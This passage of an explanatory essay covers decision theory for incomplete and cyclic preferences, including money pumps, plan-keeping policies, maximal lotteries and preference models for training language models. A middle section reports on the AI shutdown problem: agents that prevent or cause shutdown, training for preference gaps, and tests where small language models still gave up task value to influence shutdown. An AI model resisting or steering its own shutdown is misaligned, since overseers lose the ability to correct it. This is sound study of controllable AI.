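In one of Thornley's examples, an agent has to choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. The agent prefers neither, and adding a dollar to either one doesn't create a preference. It strictly prefers the egg (A) to the egg minus a dollar (A⁻), but has preferential gaps between the album (B) and each of them.

Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for such preferences in 1997, and Gustafsson discusses it in his book. The agent starts with A and can swap it for B, then swap B for A⁻. It may make both swaps, because it doesn't strictly prefer A to B or B to A⁻. If it does, it ends up with A⁻ when it could have kept A, so it has followed a dominated strategy.

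In money pumps for cyclic preferences, the exploiter always offers something the agent strictly prefers. Here the agent can refuse either swap without going against any preference, so exploitation is possible but not inevitable. The agent is at risk if it treats each swap separately. If A no longer affects its choices once it has given A up, as Gustafsson's separability principle implies, nothing rules out taking A⁻ at the second node.

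Thornley proposes that the agent should never choose an option strictly worse than one it has already turned down. An agent with this policy may still swap the egg for the album, but it will then keep the album, because it has turned down A and strictly prefers A to A⁻.

Thornley argues that the policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences. Suppose the agent turned down A and must now choose between B and C. It strictly prefers A to B, so the policy forbids B and requires C. This would conflict with the agent's preferences only if it strictly preferred B to C. In that case A ≻ B ≻ C, and transitivity would give A ≻ C, so both remaining options would be strictly worse than A. But the agent knew which choices would follow, and it would not have turned down A if they led only to worse outcomes. The conflict therefore can't arise, and the same reasoning covers larger trees.

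The proof assumes that the agent knows in advance what trades it will face and can use backward induction. Suppose the agent gives up the egg for the album and then unexpectedly has to exchange the album for either the egg minus one dollar or the egg minus two. Both are worse than the egg it gave up, so the policy permits neither. Thornley answers that we can blame such a loss on the agent's ignorance, so the loss need not show any defect in the agent's preferences.

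He also assumes that strict preference is transitive, which matters even for agents without cyclic preferences. The agent that would pay to move from C to B and from B to A, but has a preferential gap between A and C, could turn down A while planning to get C, which is not worse than A. If it were then offered B and C, it would have to take C to follow that plan, although it prefers B.

### Petersen's formal version

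Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, developed a formal rule of the same kind and proved guarantees for it. He calls an agent invulnerable if it avoids two failures. An agent is exploitable if its preferences can compel it to take a sure loss. It fails to be opportunistic if its preferences merely allow it to take a sure loss or miss a sure gain, as they do with the egg and the album.

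Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, starts with a test for a single choice. The agent eliminates every option to which it strictly prefers another, and then any option it finds exactly as good as an eliminated one. For choices made over time, the agent applies this test to whole plans. Among the plans that pass, it sets aside any that another plan had strictly beaten earlier in the tree. This last step only breaks ties, so it never requires the agent to choose against a preference.

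The main results don't require transitivity. Petersen assumes only that no loop of weak preferences contains a strict one, which is also Dean's condition for a one-way utility function. When the agent knows the whole tree and there are no chance events, the rule always leads it to an outcome that passes the test among all those available at the start. This also holds under uncertainty, but if the agent picks a plan afresh at each node, the result requires the further assumption that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. Backward induction doesn't require this assumption.

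A policy of this kind might protect the agent only by gradually giving it complete preferences. Once it has given up the egg for the album, it will reliably refuse the egg minus a dollar, as if it preferred the album. Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, asked whether every choice between unranked options adds a preference in this way, until the agent has ranked them all. Petersen calls this worry trammelling.

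His reply uses the example of a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. The two are each five metres away, in different directions. Once the mule sets off, we can predict which one it will reach, but it could have chosen either at the start, and walking towards the hay does not show that it prefers hay. Similarly, an agent that carries out one of several acceptable plans has not acquired a preference for that plan.

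This argument is weaker if the tree keeps growing in ways the agent never considered, so Petersen also proves a limit on how many gaps can close. No gaps close unless new outcomes appear, and even then some stay open. Suppose the agent can compare any two eggs, with any amount of money attached, and any two albums, but never an egg with an album. However many offers it receives, it can still choose either the best egg or the best album. In general, at least one outcome from each such family of comparable outcomes can still be chosen.

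The resulting behaviour can also differ from that of any agent with complete preferences. Thornley's example is an agent that trades A for B, trades B back for A, and then refuses to trade A for B⁺, a slightly better version of B. An agent with complete and transitive preferences would make the first two trades only if it were indifferent between A and B, and it would then prefer B⁺ to A.

### The same policy with a cycle

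An agent with the preferences A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A can follow the same policy. It starts with A and accepts C, which it prefers. The exploiter then offers B. The agent prefers B to C, but it has already turned down A and prefers A to B, so the policy forbids the trade. The agent keeps C, and the exploiter never gets to sell A back to it.

The policy also defeats the pump that takes payment at the start, which offers A⁻, then B, then C, and leaves the agent with A if it refuses all three. If the agent refuses A⁻, the policy rules out B, because the agent prefers A⁻ to B. Refusing B then rules out C, because the agent prefers B to C. The agent ends with A and has paid nothing, but at the last node it must keep A even though it prefers C.

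Thornley's proof ruled out this conflict by inferring A ≻ C from A ≻ B and B ≻ C, an inference that fails when preferences are cyclic. The policy can leave a cyclic agent with no permitted option, even in a tree it knows completely. Suppose the agent has traded A for C and refused B, and someone then offers it A⁻ for C. The policy forbids keeping C, because C is worse than the B the agent refused, and forbids taking A⁻, because A⁻ is worse than the A it gave up.

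An agent that avoids the pump in this way still has no utility function over A, B and C. At the end of the pump it keeps A when it could have C, but it would take C if offered the same two options with no history. No assignment of numbers to A and C fits both choices. A utility function could fit them only if the history were counted as part of the outcome.

### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen defended a more general way of keeping to a plan in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). As Petersen describes it, a resolute agent picks its favourite plan, assuming it will carry that plan out, and then does so even if it later prefers another. Writers on AI alignment often discuss an informal version of this idea called "updatelessness".

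An agent with cyclic preferences may have no favourite plan. It can still avoid the money pump if it rules out any plan that pays for A when another plan gets A for free, and then keeps to the plan it has chosen.

Defenders of cyclic agents have relied on similar ideas. Frederic Schick argued in 1986 that someone who foresees the coming offers can refuse one and so stop the money pump. Andreou advises the self-torturer to plan to stop at an acceptable setting. This also requires resolute choice, because he must then turn down $10,000 every week when he would rather take it. An agent with preferential gaps never has to act against its preferences in this way, because its earlier plan only decides between options when it prefers neither.

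The main objection is that the cyclic agent needs a reason to follow its plan when it now prefers to do something else. At the last node of the pump, it has already avoided the fee. C is free and the agent prefers it to A, so its only reason to keep A is that it planned to. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) has the same structure. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. You would get the money before the time came to drink, so drinking would then bring you only the illness. If you can foresee this at midnight, it is hard to see how you could intend to drink.

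Some philosophers reply that this objection rests on a misunderstanding of what plans are for. Michael Bratman argued that people need plans because they have limited time to deliberate and must coordinate their present actions with what they and others will do later. Plans can't meet these needs if people reconsider them at every step, so having settled a question is some reason not to reopen it. On this view, the agent at the last node should not compare A and C as if it had no earlier plan.

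The reply explains why it is useful to be an agent that keeps its plans, but it does not follow that keeping a plan is rational every time. Bratman himself did not think one should drink the toxin. The pump is also an awkward case for him, since nothing unexpected happens and the agent has plenty of time to think. McClennen's defence is more direct. Resolute agents avoid losses that other agents with the same preferences suffer, and he thinks a theory of rational choice should count this in their favour. His critics answer that the benefit comes from being disposed to keep A, and that by the last node the agent already has that benefit.

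### Agents as groups of subagents

Wentworth suggested in *Why Subagents?* that we can think of an agent with incomplete preferences as a group of subagents, each with its own utility function. The group prefers one option to another only if its members agree, as with the parent who followed her children's unanimous opinion. In Wentworth's version, the group trades only when it strictly prefers the new option to the one it holds. This avoids the pump with the egg and the album, because the group refuses the first swap.

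The rule can stop an agent from getting an option it prefers when the only way to reach it is to first accept an option across a gap. Suppose two friends are sharing a pizza. One likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. The other likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. Together they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have a gap between anchovy and each of the others. They have a mushroom pizza, which they can swap for anchovy, and they can then swap anchovy for pepperoni. The first friend vetoes the first swap, so they keep the mushroom pizza even though both prefer pepperoni.

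Wentworth and David Lorell later argued that such a group gains by committing in advance to trades that complete its preferences. The commitment may involve chance, so that neither member loses on average. For example, the friends could toss a coin whenever they have no joint preference. They would then make the first swap half the time and, if they make it, the second swap half the time.

| Final pizza | Tossing a coin at each gap | After the commitment |
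|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 50% | 0% |
| Anchovy | 25% | 25% |
| Pepperoni | 25% | 75% |

Under the commitment, they always make the first swap and make the second three times out of four. The chance of anchovy stays the same, and all the probability of mushroom moves to pepperoni, so both friends are better off. Their choices now fit a utility function that values anchovy and pepperoni equally and mushroom less. Wentworth and Lorell concluded that systems with incomplete preferences will tend to complete them, and that avoiding dominated strategies therefore does lead to utility maximisation.

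Thornley answered that this depends on how the group chooses. He proposed that an agent should reject any series of trades if another available series is at least as good on every one of the agent's utility functions and better on at least one, then choose freely among the rest. A far-sighted agent that follows this rule will see that it can get pepperoni and will never finish with mushroom. It would gain nothing from the commitment because it already avoids the loss.

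A short-sighted agent might keep the mushroom pizza, but Thornley thinks this would not lead it to change its preferences either, because it would not know it had missed anything. The argument works only if something far-sighted, such as a designer or a training process, sets the short-sighted agent's preferences. Thornley accepts that such a process might complete them. The usual prediction, however, is that an advanced agent will complete its own preferences to avoid dominated strategies. A designer who wants gaps in the agent's preferences can also try to keep them.

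Even a far-sighted designer gains from committing a short-sighted agent to a choice only if some offers are more likely than others. Suppose the agent has a gap between A and B. Half the time, choosing B leads to a later offer of A⁺, and the other half, choosing A leads to a later offer of B⁺. If the agent chooses A with probability p, it misses an improvement with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is. Committing it to always choose A, or always choose B, doesn't change that probability.

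Wentworth objected that an agent that plans far ahead may still not know which trades it will be offered. The friends may be offered anchovy without knowing whether pepperoni will follow. Thornley replied that the agent can treat the uncertain future as a lottery. If there is a 50 per cent chance that pepperoni will be offered later, and the agent would certainly accept it, taking anchovy now gives the agent an even chance of ending up with pepperoni or anchovy. If the agent prefers this lottery to mushroom, it will take the anchovy. If it has a preferential gap between the lottery and mushroom, keeping the mushroom is not a dominated strategy.

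Another participant in the debate found this too permissive. If pepperoni becomes available, the first swap leads to something better than mushroom, and if it does not, the swap leads to something no worse. It therefore seems that the agent should always prefer to swap. Thornley rejects the principle behind this, which says that an agent should prefer one lottery to another if it is better in some event and not worse in any. When an agent has gaps, this principle produces a cycle. Suppose it has gaps between every version of A and every version of B, and someone tosses a coin to determine what each option yields:

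| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| K | B | B |
| L | B⁻ | A⁺ |
| M | A | A |
| N | A⁻ | B⁺ |

K is better than L on heads, and there is a gap on tails, so under the principle the agent should prefer K to L. By the same reasoning, it should prefer L to M because of tails, M to N because of heads, and N to K because of tails. An agent can avoid this cycle and still follow the more cautious rule that one lottery is preferable to another if it is at least as good in every event and better in some.

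Thornley concedes a different problem, which is that an agent may not mind if its gaps close, even if nothing forces it to close them. An agent that prefers x to y usually has a reason to protect this preference, because if someone reversed it, the agent would later choose y and do worse by its present standards. An agent with a gap between x and y has no such reason. If someone gave it a preference for x, it would later choose x, and it does not object to that now. Thornley has considered training agents to want to keep their current pattern of preferences, although he would not want to rely on this.

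### Building gaps into AI systems

Thornley wants to keep the gaps because they might make an AI system easier to switch off. The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes one of Thornley's theorems about agents that can influence whether anyone presses the button. Under assumptions that include transitivity and backward induction, such an agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen without it, and will try to cause the press if it prefers what it expects to happen afterward.

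In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proposes to remove this preference by training agents to have preferences only between trajectories (possible courses of events) in which they shut down after the same length of time. The agent would prefer doing its work well to doing it badly within a life of any given length, but it would have a preferential gap between any short life and any long one. Indifference would not be enough, because a slight improvement to the longer of two lives would make an indifferent agent prefer it.

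He proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent will never give up anything to shift probability from one lifespan to another. A test question from a later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* illustrates this with an AI system that is drafting a mayor's speech and can spend time changing when it is likely to be shut down.

| | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Expected score |
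|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves shutdown alone | 60% | 4 | 9 | 6.0 |
| Influences shutdown | 30% | 3 | 8 | 6.5 |

A system that maximises its expected score will influence shutdown, but a system with preference gaps between different lifespans will only compare scores within the same lifespan, 4 with 3 and 9 with 8, and will not influence shutdown.

To train for these gaps, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward that falls when an agent keeps choosing the same lifespan. They tested it on simple agents that collected coins on a single small grid. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the tests to neural networks on many grids and to language models. On each grid, the agent has a few moves before it shuts down, and it can step on a button to get more. It plays the same grid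 repeatedly without remembering earlier runs. For a coin of value c on run i, it receives

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how often it has already chosen this lifespan, k is the number of lifespans available, and m is the most it could collect in a life of this length.

Suppose λ is 0.9 and there are two lifespans. If the agent has chosen the short one in three of four runs, choosing it again in the fifth multiplies that run's reward by 0.9, while choosing the long one multiplies it by about 1.11. The agent can't remember which lifespan it has chosen less often, so it does best by choosing each half the time. Dividing by m removes any advantage the longer life would get from having more coins within reach. The earlier study proved that any policy that maximises this reward over more than one run divides its choices evenly between lifespans and collects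 as much as possible in each.

Cullen and colleagues measure how evenly an agent chooses between lifespans with a score called neutrality, which is 0 if the agent always picks the same lifespan and 1 if it picks each of two equally often. They define usefulness as the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the lifespan it has chosen. On 200 grids not seen in training, agents trained with the ordinary reward had a neutrality of 0, while those trained with the new reward had about 0.75 with one training algorithm and 0.77 with another. The new reward also raised usefulness, by 11 and 18 per cent respectively. The ordinary agents did better on the training grids, so Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random helped the others avoid overfitting.

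The later version's language model experiments used Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two small open models. Each training question described a task and offered a better and a worse result for both a short and a long life. Before training, Qwen gave the long options an average probability of 99.5 per cent, and Llama gave them 78.9 per cent. After training, both models gave them about 50 per cent on new kinds of task and almost never chose the worse result for either lifespan.

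The question about the mayor's speech comes from a harder test, which used choices with uncertain shutdown times that the models had never trained on. The average probability of influencing shutdown fell from 62 to 30 per cent for Qwen and from 42 to 23 per cent for Llama. The share of questions on which this was the most likely answer fell from 59 to about 1 per cent for Qwen and from 53 per cent to zero for Llama. The training therefore had an effect beyond the cases it covered, but the models still fell well short of the condition, which requires that an agent never give anything up to influence shutdown. They did so about a quarter of the time. The models were also picking from labelled answers about imaginary shutdowns, which is much easier than not interfering with a real one during a long task.

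Wentworth's objection to Petersen points to a case that these questions do not cover. An agent might choose freely at the start between a plan in which someone presses the button and one in which nobody does. If it then carries out the second plan as firmly as an agent with complete preferences would, it might stop people from pressing the button. Petersen argues that the plans permissible at the start are the ones that matter, because they show where the agent has gaps in its preferences. Thornley's condition is meant to rule out an agent's giving something up at any point to prevent the pressing, but a test of it would have to give the agent the chance to do so after it had begun a plan.

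Thorstad thinks that the gaps would make agents much less capable. For example, a grid might have a coin worth 2 within reach and a coin worth 4 that the agent can reach only by pressing a button for more time. An agent that always presses the button collects 4, while a neutral agent collects 3 on average. If the second coin were worth 400, they would collect 400 and an average of 201. Both agents would still get the maximum score for usefulness, because the measure compares each run only with others of the same length. Thorstad also doubts that the evidence for shutdown resistance is strong enough to justify this loss of capability.

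Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the total number of coins would be closer to what people ordinarily mean by usefulness. They chose the other measure because an agent that maximised the total would have to prefer longer lives, which they want to avoid. Thornley expects real environments to differ from the grids, because almost any action there leaves some chance of each lifespan. The agent would then work as if it could not affect when it shut down, and would not have to choose between lifespans at random. This reduces the loss of usefulness but does not remove it, since the agent drafting the speech still accepts an expected score of 6.0 when it could have 6.5.

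A different design gives up continuity instead of completeness. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, propose that no amount of success at an agent's other tasks should outweigh an instruction to shut down. They apply incompleteness to a separate problem, learning what people want. Developers often train language models on people's choices between two answers, without letting people say that they cannot compare the two. Someone forced to choose between answers they cannot compare may choose differently next time, and a system that assumes complete preferences will wrongly treat this as irrational.

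Giving an agent cyclic preferences would not serve Thornley's purpose. Suppose an agent preferred a short life to a medium one, a medium life to a long one, and a long life to a short one. Given a choice between short and medium, it would give up resources to be shut down sooner, and given a choice between short and long, it would give up resources to stay on. A policy might stop it from trading its way around the whole cycle, but each strict preference would still give it a reason to interfere with the button. A cycle among trajectories of the same length would not give it that reason. But Thornley's agent is supposed to choose a lifespan at random and then take the best trajectory of that length, and no trajectory is best if the top candidates form a cycle.

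## How can an agent choose when every option is beaten by another?

An agent that keeps its preference cycle and protects itself with a plan still has to choose the plan. The usual advice is to choose an option that no other option beats, meaning that the agent strictly prefers no other option to it. A cycle leaves no such option, as with Mr S. and his three contracts. Committees face the same problem when their majorities form Condorcet's cycle, and most of the answers come from voting theory.

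### Rules that compare options in pairs

A cautious agent can select the smallest set of options in which every member beats everything outside the set, which voting theorists call the top cycle. If one option beats all the others, the top cycle contains only that option. If A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A and the agent prefers all three to D, the top cycle is {A, B, C}, so the rule eliminates D but does not narrow the choice among A, B and C. *Top-Cycle Rationalizability* (Sprumont and Ehlers, 2005) identifies exactly which patterns of choice from menus of different sizes fit this rule, so an observer can test whether an agent follows it.

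The top cycle can include plainly bad options. Let C⁻ be C with a small fee, and suppose the agent still prefers C⁻ to A. When all four options are available, the top cycle contains all of them. If it left out C⁻, it would also have to leave out A, which does not beat C⁻, then B, which does not beat A, and then C, which does not beat B, so nothing would be left. An agent that chooses freely from the top cycle might pay for C when it could have C for free.

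Nishimura and Ok (2018), in *Preference Structures*, avoid this by describing the agent with two relations. One contains the comparisons the agent is sure about, such as $10 over $5. It is transitive but may leave some pairs unranked. The other contains what the agent would choose from every pair, and it may have cycles. The agent first discards any option that is surely worse than another on the menu, then takes the top cycle of what remains. In the example, it discards C⁻ and keeps A, B and C.

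An observer can't see which comparisons the agent is sure about, but Nishimura's *The transitive core* (2018) shows how to extract a transitive ranking from the choices themselves. In this ranking, x is at least as good as y if, for every option z, the agent weakly prefers x to z whenever it weakly prefers y to z, and weakly prefers z to y whenever it weakly prefers z to x. Among the four options, this test ranks C above C⁻ and leaves every other pair unranked.

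Other rules do not need a separate list of sure comparisons. The uncovered set leaves out y if some x beats both y and everything that y beats. It excludes C⁻, because C beats both C⁻ and A, the only option C⁻ beats. The Copeland rule picks the options that beat the most others. With only A, B and C on the menu, all three tie. Adding C⁻, an inferior copy of C, eliminates A, because B and C now beat two options each and A still beats only one. *Approval Voting with Intransitive Preferences* (2017) uses the top cycle, the uncovered set and the Copeland rule to determine which candidates a single voter with cyclic preferences should approve.

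Rules of this kind often leave many options to choose from. *Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments* (2018) shows that when there are many options and the winner of each pair is partly random, the top cycle and the uncovered set usually contain every option.

An agent can narrow the choice further if some of its preferences are stronger than others. Suppose it prefers A to B with strength 1, B to C with strength 2, and C to A with strength 3. The split cycle rule deletes the weakest preference in each cycle, here A over B. That leaves B ≻ C ≻ A, so the agent chooses B. *On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions* (2022) treats several of these rules as different ways of deleting preferences from a cycle. The top cycle, for example, deletes all of them.

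The agent that takes B from the full menu would take A if only A and B were available, so adding C changes its choice even though it doesn't take C. This violates contraction, a standard requirement of consistent choice under which an option chosen from a menu should also be chosen from any smaller menu that still contains it. Taking the strengths of the agent's preferences into account can't prevent this, because whichever of the three options it takes, there is another it would take instead if only those two were available.

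### A number for each pair

The decision theorist Peter Fishburn developed a theory in 1982 that escapes this difficulty by adding lotteries to the menu. Its usual name is skew-symmetric bilinear utility. Instead of a number u(x) for each option, it uses a number φ(x, y) for each pair, such that x ≻ y exactly when φ(x, y) > 0. The numbers obey

φ(x, y) = −φ(y, x),

so the agent prefers x to y exactly as strongly as it disprefers y to x. For lotteries p and q, the value is an average over independent draws from each:

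φ(p, q) = Σ p(a) q(b) φ(a, b),

where the sum runs over every pair of options a and b. The numbers for pairs of sure options therefore settle how the agent compares any two lotteries.

Expected utility is the special case in which φ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y). Going round any three options, the differences then cancel:

φ(x, y) + φ(y, z) + φ(z, x) = 0.

With strengths of 1, 2 and 3 the sum is 6, so no utility function can produce them. Multiplying every φ by the same positive number doesn't change the agent's preferences, but the ratios are meaningful, and we can measure them using lotteries. With these strengths, the agent is indifferent between A and a lottery that gives B with probability 3/4 and C otherwise, since ¾ × 1 − ¼ × 3 = 0. This indifference implies that the agent prefers C to A three times as strongly as it prefers A to B.

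Brandl and Brandt (2017) show in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* that preferences have such a representation if and only if they meet three conditions. Continuity requires a strict preference to hold under small enough changes in the probabilities. Convexity implies, among other things, that an agent that prefers two lotteries to a third also prefers any mixture of the two to the third. Symmetry, a more technical condition on indifference, makes the strength of a preference the same in both directions. Fishburn was not sure whether to regard symmetry as a testable claim or a convention.

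The list includes neither transitivity nor independence. The agent in the example prefers A to B, but its preference reverses if a coin toss decides whether C replaces its choice. The value of ½A + ½C against ½B + ½C is ¼(1 − 3 − 2) = −1. The preference reverses because the agent now has some chance of comparing A with C, and it strongly prefers C to A.

Fishburn's theory also covers people whose preferences form a cycle because they always favor the lottery that is more likely to pay more, as with Butler and Pogrebna's lotteries. For these people, φ(x, y) is 1 whenever x is the larger payoff, however small the difference. According to Brandl and Brandt, the theory coincides with regret theory when the lotteries are independent. But it uses only the probabilities of each lottery's payoffs, not which payoffs occur together, so it cannot produce the earlier regret cycle over three states of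 the world. In that example, X, Y and Z each paid 1, 2 or 3 with equal chances, so they are the same lottery under Fishburn's theory.

### A lottery that nothing beats

A lottery p is maximal if φ(p, q) ≥ 0 for every lottery q on the menu. A maximal lottery always exists when the menu consists of finitely many sure options and all their mixtures, even if the preferences contain cycles.

The proof treats the choice as a game. Two players each name an option, and if the first names x and the second names y, the second pays the first φ(x, y). Either player may randomise. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that this game has a value v. The first player has a lottery that wins at least v on average whatever the second does, and the second has a lottery that limits the first player's average winnings to v. The game is the same for both players because φ(x, y) = −φ(y, x), so if one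 could guarantee a gain, the other could guarantee the same gain with the same lottery. They can't both gain from each other, so the value is zero and the first player's lottery is a maximal lottery.

In the running example the payments to the player who names the row are:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| B | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 3 | −2 | 0 |

The maximal lottery p gives A with probability 1/3, B with probability 1/2 and C with probability 1/6. Comparing it with each sure option:

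- φ(p, A) = ½ × (−1) + ⅙ × 3 = 0
- φ(p, B) = ⅓ × 1 + ⅙ × (−2) = 0
- φ(p, C) = ⅓ × (−3) + ½ × 2 = 0

Any other lottery q is a mixture of A, B and C, so φ(p, q) is an average of these three zeros. This makes p the only lottery on the menu that no other lottery beats. For instance, B beats the lottery that gives each option probability 1/3, by (−1 + 2)/3 = 1/3.

In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the strength of the preference between the other two. B gets the largest share because the strongest preference, for C over A, makes C tempting, and B beats C.

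If some sure option is unbeaten, taking it for certain is a maximal lottery, as *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) notes for majority votes. The agent therefore needs to randomise only when ordinary maximisation fails. Its choices also satisfy contraction. Taking p from the full menu is consistent with taking A from the menu of A, B and their mixtures, because p is not on the smaller menu. They satisfy expansion too, meaning that if the agent would choose a lottery from each of two menus, it would also choose it from the menu that combines them and includes all mixtures of their members. Brandl and Brandt prove that, when menus include mixtures, an agent's choices meet both requirements exactly when they come from continuous and convex preferences. They conclude that there is little reason to demand transitivity as well, since economists usually defend it as the way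 to guarantee a best option.

### After the draw

Whichever option the agent draws in the lottery, it would rather have another. It prefers C to A, A to B, and B to C. If the whole menu is still open, drawing again would not help, because the second draw would leave the agent in the same position.

Brandl and Brandt suggest in a footnote that the money pump depends on never offering the agent a mixture, meaning a lottery over the options. They write that if the agent could choose from all mixtures of the three options, it would take its favourite and would not be tempted to exchange it. That is correct until the lottery is drawn. An exploiter can then offer, for a small fee, whichever option the agent prefers to the one it drew. As in Cantwell's pump, the agent pays for an option that it could have taken for nothing at the start.

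Foresight does not save the agent from the fee if it expects to accept the swap. Suppose it knows that the exploiter will make one such offer and then leave. Drawing A will end in C⁻, drawing B in A⁻, and drawing C in B⁻. The agent can still end with each option at the probability it wanted by drawing A with probability 1/6, B with probability 1/3 and C with probability 1/2. But it pays the fee, which it could have avoided by drawing with the probabilities it originally wanted and refusing to swap.

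The policy of never choosing something worse than an option already turned down can again leave the agent with no permitted option. An agent that drew A has already turned down C, which it prefers to both A and C⁻, so the policy rules out both. Resolute choice avoids this problem by having the agent keep whatever the lottery delivers, but the agent must then act against a current preference after every draw.

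The problem disappears if the agent can have the mixture itself instead of a chance of each part. Brandl and Brandt give the example of 100 delegates who must divide a budget among education, transport, health and the military. Among their four proposals, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The unbeaten mixture is one-sixth A, one-sixth B and two-thirds C, which allots 25 per cent of the budget to education, about 27 per cent to transport, 30 per cent to health and 18 per cent to the military. No draw takes place, so the delegates never end up holding one proposal and wanting another. Mr S. still has to draw because he needs a single contract, but an agent dividing its time or money could use a mixture, provided it values a blend in proportion to its parts. Brandl and Brandt acknowledge that this condition excludes diminishing returns and departments that work better together.

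### Why a reward model cannot represent a cycle

The same mathematics has become useful in training language models. Developers commonly show people pairs of responses to a prompt, ask which is better, and train the model on the answers. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually begins by fitting a reward model, which gives every response y a score r(y). Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952 for paired comparisons:

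P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(y′) − r(y))).

The probability that y beats y′ is above one half exactly when r(y) > r(y′). The model therefore cannot predict that A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, because that would require r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). No utility function can represent a cycle for the same reason.

To see what happens when such a model meets a cycle anyway, suppose twelve people rank three responses as follows:

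| Ranking, best first | People |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 |
| B, C, A | 5 |
| C, A, B | 4 |

Seven of the twelve prefer A to B, eight prefer B to C, and nine prefer C to A. The margins are 2, 4 and 6, in the same proportions as the strengths 1, 2 and 3. If a developer collects everyone's opinion on every pair, the best-fitting reward model matches the total number of times each response wins, which is 10 for A and 13 each for B and C. It therefore gives B and C equal scores and A a lower one, and predicts that B will beat A seven times in twelve, even though seven of the twelve people prefer A.

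A richer model can keep the cycle by reading both responses before predicting which one people will prefer. This becomes slow when there are many responses, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of responses. The General Preference Model, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, instead gives each response a list of numbers, v, and scores a pair as

s(y, y′) = vᵀWv′,

where W is a fixed table of numbers with Wᵀ = −W. Swapping the responses reverses the sign of the score, as with Fishburn's φ. The model processes each response once and can then compare any two cheaply.

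If each response is represented by two numbers, the responses can be pictured as points on a circle, where each point beats those up to half a turn clockwise from it. Three evenly spaced points form a cycle, but no fourth point on the circle beats all three, because they do not fit within half a turn. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that representing a cycle together with a response that beats all its members takes more than two numbers per response. It also proves that, however many numbers are used per response, some cycles cannot be represented together with such a response.

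### Training a policy that no rival beats

Having a model of cyclic preferences does not yet tell the developer what to train the language model to say. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, answer with the game from the minimax proof. A policy π assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Two policies each produce a response, and the one whose response the preference model favours wins. Training looks for a policy that does as well as possible against its most dangerous rival:

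maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′).

By the minimax theorem, the best policy wins at least half the time against every rival. When both players use it, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing policy alone. For the twelve people above, this policy answers A a third of the time, B half the time and C a sixth of the time. Against a rival that always answers A, it wins with probability ⅓ × ½ + ½ × 5/12 + ⅙ × 9/12 = ½, and it does equally well against a rival that always answers B or always answers C.

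This policy is a maximal lottery, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) develops the connection. Voting theory also provides an argument for the policy. Arrow's impossibility theorem assumes that the group's ranking is transitive. Brandl and Brandt drop this assumption, extend the choice to lotteries, and keep Arrow's requirements that the group follow unanimous preferences and ignore unavailable options. On the widest range of individual preferences where a fair rule is possible, exactly one rule meets these requirements and treats everyone alike. The lotteries that this rule ranks as unbeaten are the maximal lotteries.

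Munos and colleagues give a case in which the usual method, maximising a fitted reward, is unstable. The population has three types of people, each making up about a third. The first type always prefers response 2 to response 1, the second always prefers 1 to 3, and the third always prefers 3 to 2. Each type is evenly split on the other pairs. The policy that maximises the fitted reward always gives response 1 if the first type is slightly rarer than the others, and always gives response 2 if it is slightly more common. The Nash policy gives each response about a third of the time and changes only a little as the population changes.

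Repeatedly training a policy to beat its current self can fail to reach the equilibrium when preferences form a cycle, because a policy that mostly answers A improves by moving towards C, then towards B, and then back towards A. Munos and colleagues add a penalty to the game for departing from a reference policy, such as the model as it was before this stage of training. The penalty is useful when the preference model is more accurate on responses like those of the reference policy, or when developers want to stay close to a policy they know is safe. The penalised game has exactly one equilibrium. At each step, their algorithm, Nash-MD, has the current policy compete against a blend of itself and the reference policy, and makes the winning responses more likely. They prove that the latest policy, not just the average of all past policies, approaches the equilibrium at a rate proportional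 to 1/T after T steps. The proof covers policies that store a separate probability for every response, which a large neural network does not do.

Munos and colleagues also tested their method on summarising text, with another language model, PaLM 2 Large, as the judge. PaLM 2 Large chose the best Nash-MD version's summaries over those of a model trained with a reward model about 60 per cent of the time. They say this does not show that their method is better, because the two systems learned from different models of human preference and they did not compare the quality of those models.

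### How often do pooled judgements cycle?

How much this helps depends on how common cycles are. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, without ties, a reward function can agree with every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. This holds for every way of scoring responses, not only Bradley and Terry's.

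With three responses, there are six possible rankings. Liu and colleagues drew the proportions of people holding each ranking at random and found a cycle in about 6 per cent of cases. The figure rises quickly with more responses. If at least three people each rank n responses at random, the probability of a cycle somewhere among them is at least

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

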